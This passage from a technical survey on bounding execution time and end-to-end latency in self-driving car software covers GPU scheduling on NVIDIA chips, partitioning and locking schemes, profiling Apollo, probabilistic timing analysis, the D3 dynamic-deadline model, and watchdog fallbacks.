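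The link from hardware channels to particular lines of code is the most useful addition, because aviation's objectives barely cover it. The evidence is thin so far. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a matrix multiplication with a 30-millisecond deadline missed it in about half of 100 runs when a memory-heavy program ran alongside, and in none when a monitor froze the other program at busy moments. The description is inconsistent about whether the two programs ran on separate cores or the same one. If they shared a core, some of the delay was ordinary competition for processor time. The monitor also checked only every 50 milliseconds, which is longer than the deadline, so the lack of missed deadlines may be partly due to how the two programs happened to line up. Khelassi and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave chips with GPUs to future work.

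### How far car makers have an equivalent

ISO 26262 addresses the same problem in general terms. Developers have to show that tasks meet their deadlines, and the standard's requirement of freedom from interference extends to timing, so a less critical program must not delay a critical one enough to violate a safety requirement. MASTECS (2021), an EU-funded project on multi-core timing, describes the standard's guidance as deliberately generic, intended to apply to any architecture. Part 11, an informative part on semiconductors, discusses multi-core components, but the standard has no equivalent of aviation's itemised objectives for finding each interference channel and testing with everything running. Rapita Systems' *Multicore Timing analysis for Critical Systems* draws the same contrast between the two industries.

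A car maker could adopt the aviation objectives voluntarily. They suit a control unit with a few cores and a fixed set of programs quite well. On a driving computer, however, every software update changes the "final configuration" that the tests have to cover, unless the developer has first shown that the partitions hold. The measurements on shared caches and memory banks suggest that this is difficult to show.

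## Predicting when work on a GPU will finish

Engineers draw up the schedule for a processor's cores themselves, although interference between the cores disrupts it. On a GPU, the chip maker's software and hardware determine when a kernel runs and what runs beside it. To bound a kernel's response time, an analyst needs to know how long it may wait to start and how long it takes once it is running. Most of the research covers NVIDIA's chips, and much of what is publicly known about the waiting on them comes from experiments by a group at the University of North Carolina.

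### From launch to completion

*Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs* (Bakita and Anderson, 2023) reconstructs a kernel's route through the chip from patents, open-source driver code and experiments. The route starts when host code calls NVIDIA's CUDA library. The library writes a description of the kernel, including where its code starts, how many thread blocks it has and its priority, and puts a launch command in a queue that the GPU reads directly. This avoids a call to the operating system, but *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management* (Bakita and Anderson, 2024) points out that it also makes launches hard to monitor. The operating system that schedules the processor cores therefore can't easily see or delay work for the GPU.

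The programmer places each kernel in a stream, a queue whose entries run one after another. Kernels in different streams may overlap, but the CUDA library maps streams onto a limited number of hardware queues, called channels. The default was eight on the desktop systems that Bakita and Anderson tested in 2024, but they observed only four on a Jetson Orin and two on its predecessor, the Jetson Xavier. When a program uses more streams than channels, unrelated streams wait for each other. In one test on a desktop GPU with eight channels, Bakita and Anderson launched four kernels into each of nine streams. Eight streams started almost at once, while the ninth waited until the GPU had dispatched all the work in the first stream. With nine channels, all nine streams ran at the same time.

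The host program can also wait at points that aren't obvious from its source code. An ordinary copy between processor and GPU memory blocks the host code until the copy is complete, and the copy can't start until earlier kernels in its stream have finished. CUDA's default stream, the NULL stream, follows special rules that the documentation doesn't describe in enough detail to predict its behaviour.

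If several processes (programs with separate memory address spaces) use the GPU, its hardware scheduler normally switches between them. Only one process at a time can use the GPU's main computing part. At each switch, the GPU may have to save the registers of all its processing units to memory, and the next process's data may no longer be in the cache.

Within a turn, the GPU sorts waiting kernels by priority and arrival time and moves them into a small table, which has 32 slots on one desktop model. It then assigns thread blocks from the kernels in the table to streaming multiprocessors, which contain the arithmetic cores. A block normally stays on its multiprocessor until it finishes.

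A multiprocessor runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, that execute the same instruction together. If threads in a warp take different sides of a branch, the warp has to go through both. When the sides take 10 and 30 cycles, the warp needs about 40, but a static analysis for an ordinary core would count only the longer side. *A Perspective on Safety and Real-Time Issues for GPU Accelerated ADAS* (Sañudo Olmedo, Capodieci and Cavicchioli, 2018) notes that heavy branching is rare in work that suits a GPU. Static WCET analysis faces a greater obstacle because it starts from machine code, and NVIDIA keeps even the encoding of its GPU instructions secret. The analysis also needs a model of the processor. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (Lesage, Boniol and colleagues, 2024) lists a simulator of NVIDIA's 2016 Pascal design among the few attempts to build one.

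While the kernel runs, it competes with the processor cores for main memory. Sañudo Olmedo and colleagues consider this contention the most worrying threat to GPU timing. They cite tests in which memory-heavy programs on the processor cores degraded a GPU program's performance by up to 100 per cent, and memory-heavy GPU work increased delays on the cores almost sixfold. The NVIDIA chips tested are several generations older than Orin, but Orin's processor cores and GPU still share a single main memory.

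Finally, the host code has to detect when the kernel has finished. It can keep checking, which occupies a core, or wait for an interrupt, which Linux may handle late or in the wrong priority order. Timing faults that seem to come from the GPU can also originate on the CPU side. In *Want Predictable GPU Execution?*, Wagle, Tong and colleagues investigated unexplained glitches in CUDA kernels and warn of system management interrupts, during which a PC's firmware briefly takes over the CPU.

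### How long an urgent kernel can wait

Suppose a pedestrian detector launches an urgent kernel that needs 2 milliseconds, just after a map program has launched a kernel that fills the GPU for 12 milliseconds. If nothing can interrupt the map kernel, the urgent one finishes after 14 milliseconds, seven times its running time. Analysts can add this wait as a fixed term to the response-time formula from the previous section, but only if they know the longest kernel that any other program might launch.

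The result depends on the GPU's scheduling rules. Suppose both kernels belong to one process, the urgent one has higher priority, and the map kernel's blocks run in four waves of 3 milliseconds each. The GPU can start the urgent blocks before the waves still waiting, so the urgent kernel waits at most 3 milliseconds and finishes within 5.

If the kernels belong to two processes that take turns of 2 milliseconds, the urgent kernel waits for at most one turn and finishes within 4 milliseconds, plus the time needed to switch. With six other busy processes, it may have to wait for six turns and again finish after 14 milliseconds. An analyst who doesn't know which rules apply has to assume the worst of these cases.

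### Inferring the rules from outside

The North Carolina group tried to find the scheduling rules by experiment. *Inferring Scheduling Policies of an Embedded CUDA GPU* (Otterness, Yang and colleagues) was the first paper from this work. Later in 2017, *GPU Scheduling on the NVIDIA TX2* (Amert, Otterness and colleagues) gave a much fuller account. The Jetson TX2 was an embedded computer with the same GPU architecture as the Drive PX2, NVIDIA's car computer at the time.

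The test kernels only kept a multiprocessor busy for a set time, such as one second. Each block recorded its start time, its end time and the multiprocessor it ran on. In one experiment, two tasks launched six kernels into three streams, with memory copies in between. The researchers plotted the blocks on a timeline and looked for rules that would produce the order they saw.

For programs that share one process, the core of the result is a queue of queues:

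- A kernel joins its stream's queue when the host code launches it.
- When it reaches the front of that queue, it also joins a central queue for the computing engine.
- Only the kernel at the front of the central queue can have its blocks assigned, and only when a multiprocessor has enough free threads.
- The kernel leaves the central queue when all its blocks have started, and leaves its stream's queue when they have all finished.

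An analyst can use such rules to determine which kernels may run ahead of a given one. The GPU can still waste time under these rules, because a small kernel that would fit in the free space has to wait if the kernel at the front of the queue has blocks too large to fit.

Timing was harder to predict for programs in separate processes, which is how developers usually write them. The GPU ran these processes in turns, which added overhead and made execution times vary, and stream priorities had no effect. Putting all the GPU programs into one process would make their timing more predictable, but they would lose the memory separation that keeps a fault in one from corrupting another.

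In 2018, Bakita, Otterness and colleagues tested whether the rules held more widely in *Scaling Up*. They wrote a checker that steps through a recorded timeline and reports any event that breaks a rule. It covered 6 of the group's 16 rules. In small tests, the rules held on GPUs from three NVIDIA generations (Maxwell, Pascal and Volta), which included all the company's major designs since late 2014.

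These rules failed on a 2012 model from the older Kepler generation. In the test that showed this, one stream held kernels 1 and 2, and another held kernel 3. On the newer chips, kernel 3 runs while kernel 2 is still waiting for kernel 1 to finish. On the Kepler chip, kernel 3 had to wait behind kernel 2, as if all the streams fed into a single queue. A bound calculated from the newer chips' rules would have been wrong on the older chip, and a programmer could not have found the error by reading the program's code.

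Complex workloads also caused problems, with only about 13 per cent of 2,000 random 40-kernel tests passing on a desktop GPU. The violations never exceeded a few microseconds. The researchers suspected that the time stamps were slightly inaccurate because each block has to read the clock itself. Their first checks supported this explanation but had not confirmed it. If it is correct, these failures don't disprove the rules, but the method still can't distinguish a small measurement error from a small violation.

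The 2024 study by Bakita and Anderson corrected one of the 2017 rules by showing that a kernel at the front of its stream joins the central queue only if the program has enough channels. They also found false assumptions in three published methods for managing or analysing GPU work, each of which could make time bounds too low. One method assumed that copies to and from the GPU could always run at the same time, when they may conflict. Bakita and Anderson report that their new rules hold on all nine GPUs they tested, which were released between 2016 and 2022 and include the Jetson Orin. This is good evidence that NVIDIA's scheduling changes less between generations than the Kepler result suggested, but researchers were still finding mistakes that mattered for safety seven years after the first rules.

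Car makers may know more than academics about how NVIDIA's GPUs schedule work. *WIP Deadline based Scheduling for GPU with Preemption Support* describes scheduling on NVIDIA's Drive PX2 but omits some details because of a non-disclosure agreement. A developer with access to such information could check the inferred rules against it. That would not resolve the wider concern raised in 2018 by Yang, Otterness and colleagues, who found that NVIDIA's improvements mostly served throughput and speed rather than predictability.

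### One application at a time

The simplest fix is a lock that lets only one application use the GPU at a time while others wait. Bakita and Anderson list the System Task Manager in NVIDIA's DriveOS as one system that does this. The lock makes waiting times easier to analyse, but it wastes capacity whenever the application holding it can't fill the GPU. In a later test on a desktop GPU, one run of YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in images, used only 40 per cent of the multiprocessors on average.

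*COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti, 2024) measures the effects of such a lock on a Jetson AGX Xavier. The COOK tool replaces functions in the CUDA library with versions that acquire and release the lock, so the applications need no changes. The paper compares three ways of applying the lock. The "callback" version puts the lock and unlock steps into the stream, before and after each operation. The "synced" version makes the host code take the lock, launch the operation and wait for it to finish. The "worker" version leaves that waiting to a thread on another core, so the application can continue.

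Without a lock, two copies of a matrix-multiplication program running together took about 28 million cycles, compared with 8 million for one copy alone. Some of their kernels took up to 5.5 times as long as the fastest run. In an industrial network that helps a drone detect and avoid obstacles, fewer than 0.5 per cent of kernels took more than 10 times as long, but the worst took 1,200 times as long. With that slowdown, a kernel that normally takes 5 microseconds would take 6 milliseconds.

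The synced and worker versions kept the two programs' kernels apart, but the callback version did not. For the matrix program, all three made long delays much rarer but did not remove the worst ones. For the drone network, the synced version reduced the extreme to about 200 times and the worker version to 800. One copy of the network running alone also had an extreme of about 200, so a large part of the variation has causes other than sharing the GPU. Lesage and colleagues attribute the delays that remain under the lock to shared software, lost cache contents and the time taken to switch between programs.

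The lock also reduced the number of inferences (complete runs of the network) per second:

| Drone network | No lock | Callback | Synced | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 113 | 37 | 67 | 84 |
| Each of two copies running together | 49 | 32 | 25 | 26 |

With two copies running, the versions that isolated the kernels roughly halved total throughput, from 98 inferences a second to 50 or 52. The extra waiting breaks up the long sequences of operations that normally keep the GPU supplied with work. The code to maintain is fairly small, about 300 lines for the synced version and 1,200 for the worker version. The study leaves out memory contention with the CPU cores, and it measures running times but doesn't derive an upper bound.

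Exclusive use also simplifies the safety argument. In their paper on certifying hybrid architectures, Lesage and colleagues extend PHYLOG, the previous section's method for finding interference on multi-core chips, to cover accelerators. They classify a chip's components as initiators, which start memory accesses; targets, which receive them; and transporters, which carry them. A GPU is a target when it receives commands from a processor core and an initiator when it fetches data.

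If only one application uses the GPU at a time, an analyst can treat the GPU as one initiator, because all the traffic belongs to that application regardless of which multiprocessor runs which thread. With several applications, the analyst would have to know how the GPU divides its processing units between them, which NVIDIA doesn't publish. The paper presents a way of modelling chips and reports no timing measurements, but it gives a reason to accept the throughput lost by running applications one at a time.

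### Priorities, deadlines and preemption

A developer can avoid some of that loss by letting applications share the GPU and interrupting the less urgent ones. *Tegra GPU Scheduling Improvements*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for car computers, describes three priority classes. The highest is for critical applications with small workloads that must meet rendering deadlines, typically at 60 frames a second. The lowest is for long-running or possibly misbehaving programs. Developers can also set the length of an application's time slice.

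How quickly a GPU can interrupt work depends on its age. NVIDIA GPUs from before the 2016 Pascal generation had to let running blocks finish, so a kernel made up of one long wave of blocks could hold up everything else. Pascal introduced preemption between individual instructions. In 2018, Sañudo Olmedo and colleagues expected this to make scheduling more efficient and predictable, and researchers used it to run the GPU task with the nearest deadline first.

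Such preemption would reduce the urgent kernel's wait behind the 12-millisecond map kernel to the time the GPU takes to save one program's state and load another's. But a GPU has separate engines for computing and for copying data, and Bakita and Anderson found in 2024 that a published deadline scheduler wrongly assumed it could preempt them together. Part of the interrupted task's work could continue and delay the urgent task. Timing bounds for this kind of scheduler therefore have to account for every engine a task uses and the time spent switching.

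Preemption also doesn't stop programs on the CPU cores from competing with the GPU for memory. Sañudo Olmedo and colleagues describe one remedy that intercepts CUDA calls and uses MemGuard-style limits to slow the CPU cores while an important GPU kernel runs. Another remedy divides a kernel's warps into some that fetch data and some that compute, so that a scheduler can control when the kernel uses main memory.

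### Dividing the GPU between programs

Spatial partitioning gives each program its own multiprocessors, so several can run at once without waiting for each other's blocks. NVIDIA's hardware version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), is available only on its top data-centre chips. Bakita and Anderson showed in 2023 that every NVIDIA GPU since 2013 supports a basic form of spatial partitioning. The description sent with each kernel includes a little-known field for switching off chosen processing units. Their library, libsmctrl, sets this field just before the description goes to the GPU.

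One experiment tested dividing a desktop GPU's processing units between two copies of YOLOv2. One copy running alone took 24 milliseconds per image on average. Its average rose to 40 milliseconds with a second copy running, and to 82 when the second copy malfunctioned and launched many extra kernels. Giving each copy half of the processing units brought the average back down to 45 milliseconds.

However, partitioning increased the longest time to process an image next to the malfunctioning copy from 111 to 157 milliseconds. About 7 per cent of the partitioned runs were extreme outliers. Bakita and Anderson suspected a synchronisation problem inside CUDA, because they saw no such outliers in their other partitioning experiments. These outliers matter more than the average for meeting a deadline, so until someone explains them, the test is weak support for using the method in a car.

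Partitions can also delay each other through the parts of the GPU they still share. On a GPU with 32 kernel slots, Bakita and Anderson filled every slot with high-priority kernels restricted to one partition. A lower-priority kernel in the other partition then couldn't start new blocks for about 0.2 seconds, although its own multiprocessors were free. They recommend using no more streams than slots, or giving all kernels the same priority. libsmctrl also requires programs to share one process, and therefore one address space.

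*Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (Bakita and Anderson, 2025) introduced nvtaskset, a tool that removes that last requirement. It builds on NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets separate processes use the GPU at the same time. NVIDIA did not offer this service on its embedded chips when Bakita and Anderson wrote the 2023 paper, but it did by 2025.

On its own, the service is a poor way to guarantee a program its share of the GPU, because it limits how many processing units a program can use without specifying which ones. In one test, three programs were each allowed up to half of a GPU. After one finished, the remaining two kept sharing the same half and left the other half idle. The new tool avoids this by assigning specific units to each program, without requiring changes to the programs.

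A more serious weakness, which the tool inherits from NVIDIA's service, is that a program accessing memory outside its allowed range may crash every program that uses the service. The freedom from interference requirement in ISO 26262 is meant to rule out this kind of spreading failure. The main tests also ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU with its own memory, so they are weak evidence about a car chip on which the GPU competes with the processor cores for memory. Even on the A100, MIG protected a program better from others that used memory heavily, probably because MIG divides the memory as well.

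Another objection to partitioning by multiprocessor, which Lesage and colleagues point out, is that it relies on features NVIDIA hasn't documented. Under aviation's guidance on electronic hardware, AMC 20-152A, developers have to use a bought-in chip within the limits its manufacturer specifies. Car makers aren't bound by this guidance, but an update could still break their partitioning by changing a feature that NVIDIA never promised to keep. NVIDIA could remove much of the difficulty by documenting and supporting these features.

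### Accelerators with a narrower job

A developer can also move some neural networks off the GPU and onto an accelerator built for them. These accelerators support only certain operations, such as convolution and pooling, and usually give programs less freedom in how they run. Lesage and colleagues use the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) as an example. Its hardware design and software are open source, so an analyst can see how it divides and schedules work.

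How the NVDLA accelerator connects to the rest of the chip matters as much as its internal design. In one arrangement, it keeps its data in its own memory and only responds to requests from the processor cores. An analyst can then treat it much like a memory device, after checking that its internal traffic doesn't affect anything outside. In another, it fetches data from main memory, where it competes with the cores as a GPU would. If several applications use different parts of the accelerator, those parts may also compete with each other.

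An accelerator built for a narrow purpose can still be poorly documented. The neural processing unit in NXP's i.MX 8M Plus chip has little public documentation beyond a high-level description, so Lesage and colleagues would still need to limit it to one application and measure its memory traffic. Also, if a network contains an operation that the accelerator doesn't support, the runtime software may move that operation to a processor core, where it takes time that the core's schedule doesn't include.

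## Meeting deadlines across a whole driving program

How quickly a self-driving car reacts depends on its end-to-end latency, the time from a sensor reading to the control command based on it. An engineer could have a time bound for every task and GPU kernel and still not know this latency. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), every extra 100 milliseconds of latency adds 3 metres of travel before the car starts to brake.

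A system with a low average latency can still have dangerously slow runs, so engineers also look at tail latency, the latency of the slowest small fraction of runs. They often give it as the 99th percentile, the time that only one run in a hundred exceeds. In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) analysed driving data from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and found that the 99th percentile of its perception time was 3.3 times the mean. If the mean were 100 milliseconds, one frame in a hundred would take more than 330 milliseconds, which at ten frames a second is about one every ten seconds. During each of these slow frames, a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel at least 6.9 metres further than during an average frame.

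### Delays between tasks

A driving program consists of components that send each other messages. Many developers connect them with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of software libraries for robots, or with similar software. Some components use callbacks, which are functions that run when an event occurs, such as a camera frame arriving. Others run at fixed intervals, even if nothing new has arrived.

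Suppose perception takes 30 milliseconds per camera frame, planning takes 40 and control takes 5, for a total of 75. Perception starts as soon as a frame arrives, but the planner starts every 100 milliseconds and the controller every 10. If perception finishes just after the planner has started, its result waits almost 100 milliseconds for the next start. The finished plan may then wait almost 10 more for the controller. The end-to-end latency can therefore approach 185 milliseconds, even though every task finishes within its own time budget. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 3.3 metres in the extra 110 milliseconds.

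Timers also magnify small delays. In this example, a perception result that comes 1 millisecond too late for the planner reaches the controller 100 milliseconds later than it otherwise would. *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software* (Alcon, Brando and colleagues) describes the same effect in Apollo, where a small variation in one module can grow as it passes through the modules that depend on it.

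Queues cause a different kind of delay. Suppose a busy scene slows perception to 50 milliseconds per frame while frames keep arriving every 33. If perception handles every frame in order, it falls ten frames behind within a second, and the newest frame waits half a second. ROS and CyberRT, the framework in newer versions of Apollo, can instead discard a waiting message when a newer one arrives. This keeps the data fresh, but the program may skip the only frame that shows a cyclist between two parked vans.

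Sensor fusion software combines detections from cameras, lidar and radar. It can wait for the slowest sensor, which adds delay, or combine the latest result from each, although these results describe different moments. If the car is approaching a stationary lorry at 30 metres a second, a radar reading that is 100 milliseconds old puts the lorry 3 metres too far away unless the software corrects for the car's movement.

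### Testing Apollo's use of time and memory

To find out how long such a program takes to run, a developer has to be able to measure it. In *En-Route*, Alcon, Tabani and colleagues tried to measure an early, ROS-based version of Apollo, focusing on its perception module.

ISO 26262 includes resource-usage tests for when developers integrate their software. The tests measure the shortest and longest execution time of each software item and the memory it needs for code, data, stack (temporary storage for function calls) and heap (memory it requests while running). They also check whether the schedule lets every task finish by its deadline. According to the standard, some of these tests require the real hardware or a suitable emulator. For an engine controller, the result can be a simple table that compares each function's measured processor time and memory use with its budget.

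The researchers began with nvprof, NVIDIA's tool for recording how long GPU work takes. Apollo stopped making progress whenever they ran it under nvprof, even in modules that don't use the GPU. They left the perception module running for 24 hours in case it was only slow, but it still made no progress. Even a print statement at the earliest possible point in the code produced no output.

They then wrote two small programs to look for the cause. One launched GPU kernels from several threads, and the other did so from inside ROS. The profiler worked with both. The researchers suspected some of the closed-source libraries that Apollo loads, but couldn't confirm it. Apollo ran normally only when they started nvprof with recording turned off, so they had to mark each stretch of code they wanted to measure.

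Marking the code was difficult because Apollo ran its neural networks through a modified version of Caffe, a machine-learning library. Caffe launches the kernels beneath several layers of function calls, so a programmer reading Apollo's code can't easily see where GPU work begins. The researchers wrote a script that automatically added start and stop commands to all the functions.

Stopping the test was also awkward. Apollo runs until someone interrupts it, but the interrupt signal could reach the profiler first and destroy the recording. The researchers set the profiler to finish after a fixed time and stopped Apollo only after that.

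The researchers found no suitable tool for measuring how much GPU memory each part of the program used, so they paused the program at chosen lines with a debugger and used NVIDIA's system-management tool to check how much memory was in use at each pause.

The tools for ordinary processor code were little better. The tool that Apollo's developers recommended showed only one of the five running perception components and attributed 95 per cent of the time to a "sleep" function. Another tool didn't work with perception, and a third gave incomplete results. The researchers worked out, partly by hand, which functions call which, and inserted their own timers.

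With these workarounds, Alcon and colleagues obtained detailed timings on a Jetson Xavier. When perception used lidar, three components (lidar processing, traffic-light recognition and fusion) each took almost a third of the total execution time and ran almost without a break. In the lidar component, the GPU kernel that took the most time was a matrix multiplication. It ran 368 times and took 0.41 milliseconds on average, ranging from 0.03 to 1.52. Copying data to and from the GPU took about 23 per cent of the component's GPU time.

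Processor-side memory use rose to 1.3 gigabytes within about 100 milliseconds of the start and then stayed there. Each application component in Denzinger and colleagues' motion controller needs only kilobytes.

The study shows that developers can make these measurements, although much of the work was manual. NVIDIA has since replaced nvprof with newer tools, so the 24-hour stall may no longer occur. The 1.52 milliseconds is only the longest of 368 runs on recorded data, so other runs could take longer. The runs probably also include network layers of different sizes. If so, the range doesn't show how much the time varies for the same work. ISO 26262 may also require developers to show that the measuring tools are reliable enough.

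A single module is hard to measure when it runs only as part of the whole program. Later work, described in *Enabling unit testing of already-integrated AI software systems*, therefore turned Apollo's modules into standalone programs.

### Run times that depend on the scene

Alcon, Tabani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Timing of Autonomous Driving Software* that the software's running time varies with what the car sees as well as with the complex hardware.

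The neural networks are often fairly regular, because a trained network of fixed size does much the same matrix multiplications for an empty road as for a crowded one. Alcon and colleagues trace much of the variation in execution time to the number, type and position of the objects that the network detects. The code that runs after the network may treat a pedestrian differently from a car, and a pedestrian on the road differently from one on the pavement.

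Gog and colleagues tested three object trackers in a driving simulator and found that the median running time of each rose as they added vehicles and pedestrians. Speed can also increase the time needed for prediction, because a faster car has to look further ahead, and some prediction networks take time in proportion to how far ahead they look. The car also travels further during each millisecond of that added time.

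A developer can still get a worst-case time bound by limiting the number of objects tracked. If a tracker needs 2 milliseconds per object and a normal street contains ten objects, it usually takes 20 milliseconds. A limit of 100 objects requires a budget of 200 milliseconds, and nine-tenths of that goes unused on a normal street. The developer also has to decide which objects the tracker should ignore when there are more than 100.

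Running time varies even more for models that write out their reasoning. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with about 2 billion parameters for the DRIVE AGX Thor computer. It produces a trajectory from camera images and navigation instructions. It also writes an explanation of what it is doing and why, but only when the situation calls for one.

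*英伟达博客发声*, from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, reports that in routine driving the model can output a special marker that ends its reasoning immediately. It still processes 22 image frames from six cameras in each cycle and computes a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. In a complicated scene, it first writes a full explanation, and longer explanations take longer to generate. If each word-like unit of text took 5 milliseconds, for example, a 20-unit explanation would add 100 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel 3 metres.

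A summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, labelled as AI-generated, gives a latency on Thor of 160 to 190 milliseconds from pixels to trajectory. At 30 metres a second, the car would travel 4.8 to 5.7 metres in that time, not counting any delay in the controller or brakes. The summary attributes this speed to two optimisations, TensorRT and DFlash2, but it is unclear from the summary whether the range includes full explanations or whether 190 milliseconds is a maximum. DFlash2 uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several units of text and the main model checks them together. This is faster on average, but the time varies with how many drafted units the main model accepts.

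Without those conditions, the range is useful for comparing designs but can't serve as a worst-case bound. Latency also depends on the hardware. *Training Cars to Reason* gives a latency of 99 milliseconds for an earlier and larger model, Alpamayo-R1, but that figure is for an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* for the related Jetson AGX Thor gives the time to process a prompt as an average rather than a maximum.

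A developer could limit the length of the explanation, which would bound that part of the running time. But the limit would mainly affect complicated scenes, where the model is supposed to reason at length.

### Estimating the tail from measurements

When static analysis gives no usable bound, engineers commonly measure the program many times, take the longest time and add a margin. A hybrid method measures short pieces of code and combines their times with the kind of path calculation that static tools use. In Automotive IQ's *Against all levels of abstraction*, Guillem Bernat of the tool vendor Rapita Systems argues for measuring the full software on the real hardware, because a model built on inaccurate timings is useless. The argument is sound for chips whose makers keep the details secret. But the measurements guarantee nothing about runs that the engineers did not observe. Engineers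 choose the margin from experience, and no calculation connects it to the probability that a run will exceed the resulting limit.

Probabilistic timing analysis tries to supply that connection. It uses extreme-value theory, the statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. An engineer divides the measured runs into blocks of, say, 100, and keeps only the longest time in each. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of a small family of curves as the blocks grow. For the Gumbel curve, a common choice, the probability that the longest time in a block exceeds x is

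1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the position of the curve and β its spread. Suppose the best fit has μ at 50 milliseconds and β at 2. The engineer wants a budget that only one run in a billion exceeds, which corresponds to about one block in 10 million. The formula gives about 82 milliseconds.

Exceeding a time budget once in a billion runs still matters for a large fleet. At ten runs a second, a car would exceed the budget about once in 28,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, some car would exceed it about every three days.

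The estimate is also sensitive to the choice of curve. The full family has a third parameter for how slowly the tail decays, which the Gumbel curve sets to zero. Setting it to 0.1 instead, with the same μ and β, raises the budget from 82 to 130 milliseconds. With 10,000 measured runs, the engineer has only 100 block maxima, too few to tell the two curves apart with confidence.

The standard calculation assumes that the runs are independent and follow the same distribution. Consecutive camera frames usually show the same street, so slow frames tend to cluster. Extreme-value theory allows some dependence, and engineers can test for it and reduce its effect by using larger blocks or measuring runs further apart. But driving from a motorway into a city centre changes the distribution.

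A harder condition to meet is that the test runs must be representative, which means they include the conditions that produce the longest execution times in service, or others at least as bad. No statistical test on the measured times can show that they do. In Iorga and colleagues' Raspberry Pi tests, an automatic search found a far larger slowdown than hand-tuned competing programs had caused. Even a curve that perfectly fitted the times measured with the hand-tuned programs would not have revealed the larger slowdown.

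Some researchers have therefore proposed processors with randomised caches, so that unlucky memory layouts appear in tests with a known probability. This makes the timing variation caused by hardware easier to sample, but it doesn't help testers sample the variation caused by unusual street scenes.

A crowded junction can slow detection, tracking and prediction together, so multiplying their probabilities of exceeding their time budgets, as if they were independent, would make a joint delay look far too rare. Adding the probabilities gives a safe upper bound on the chance that any task exceeds its budget, however closely the tasks are linked. If each of five tasks does so at most once in a billion runs, the chance that at least one does is at most five in a billion. The budgets still have to allow for the waiting between tasks.

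### Deadlines that change with the situation

A fixed deadline also assumes that the car always has the same amount of time to react. Gog and colleagues compare two object detectors. The slower, more accurate one can recognise a pedestrian 72 metres away, and the faster one only at 40 metres. At 7 metres a second, the car needs 7.66 metres to stop with the fast detector and 11.14 with the slow one. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, only the fast detector lets the car stop in time. At 17 metres a second, the car needs 43.43 metres to stop with the fast detector, which is more than that detector's 40-metre range, so the car needs the accurate one.

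The D3 (Dynamic Deadline-Driven) execution model recalculates the end-to-end deadline as the car drives. A "deadline policy" estimates the stopping distance from the car's speed and reaction time, compares it with the distance to other road users, and divides the available time between the components. Each component then adjusts its work to get the best result it can within its share. The detector can switch to a smaller network, and some planners can start with a rough path and refine it until their time runs out.

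If a component still misses its deadline, D3 runs a handler that supplies a substitute result. A planner's handler might reuse the previous plan, adjusted for the car's new position. The late computation can stop or continue in the background to improve the next result. Later components also receive notice of the delay, so they can start with incomplete input or use a faster method. After several missed deadlines, the policy can switch to a backup mode that brakes or pulls over. The policy has its own deadline, and missing it triggers the same backup mode.

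In 50 kilometres of difficult simulated driving, the car had 78 collisions when components ran at fixed intervals based on worst-case estimates, and 25 with D3's changing deadlines, a reduction of 68 per cent. But most of the improvement didn't depend on changing the deadlines. Starting each component as soon as its inputs arrived reduced the collisions to 36, and the best fixed deadline with handlers reduced them to 34. Changing the deadlines reduced them by a further 26 per cent, to 25.

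One scenario shows why a single deadline is hard to choose. A person steps out from behind a truck while the car is travelling at 12 metres a second. Of five fixed deadlines between 125 and 500 milliseconds, only 200 milliseconds avoided a collision. With longer deadlines the car reacted too late, and with the shortest the detector was too inaccurate to recognise the person in time. D3 also avoided the collision, but at 13 metres a second every configuration hit the person, including D3's.

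According to sysartifacts' *D3*, outside evaluators reproduced the paper's results on a machine the researchers provided. The machine had two server processors and two desktop GPUs, so the timings don't apply to a car's computer. In the collision tests, only the detector adapted to the deadline.

Without handlers, the program missed 0.6 per cent of its end-to-end deadlines. With handlers it missed none, but some of the outputs that arrived on time were substitutes. D3 therefore makes it much more likely that the car has some command to follow by the deadline. The quality of that command still depends on the scene. The choice between networks relies on measured running times. The researchers measured a delay of about 0.1 milliseconds before a handler starts, but they did not prove an upper bound on the time it takes to start and run one.

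### Watchdogs and fallback outputs

A watchdog, a timer that triggers a fallback unless the program resets it in time, can provide a firmer limit. Car makers have long used watchdogs in ordinary control units. In a self-driving car, the driving program could send a new trajectory to a separate microcontroller every 100 milliseconds, and the microcontroller could take over if none arrived within 150. It would take over whatever caused the delay, including a GPU scheduling rule that NVIDIA has not disclosed.

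Apollo includes a software version of this idea. Alcon and colleagues describe a Monitor module that watches the other modules and the hardware, and a Guardian module that intervenes when Monitor detects a failure. If they run on the same computer as the programs they supervise, a fault that freezes the whole computer also stops them, which is why a watchdog needs its own clock and processor.

The timeout must leave enough time for the fallback to work. ISO 26262 uses the term "fault-tolerant time interval" for the shortest time between a fault and the dangerous event it could cause if nothing intervened. The system must detect the fault and respond to it within this interval. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 4.5 metres during a 150-millisecond timeout, before the fallback starts. The timer and the fallback code can be small enough for static timing analysis, so this part of the system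 can keep the traditional worst-case guarantee.

However, the watchdog guarantees only the time at which the fallback starts. If the car continues along its last trajectory, that trajectory doesn't account for anything that has appeared since it was planned. If the car brakes hard, the vehicle behind may hit it. The watchdog can also miss a planner that sends plans on time but bases them on old camera frames, unless each plan includes the timestamp of the sensor data it used. Even when a plan arrives on time, the system needs a separate check of its content to judge whether it is safe.

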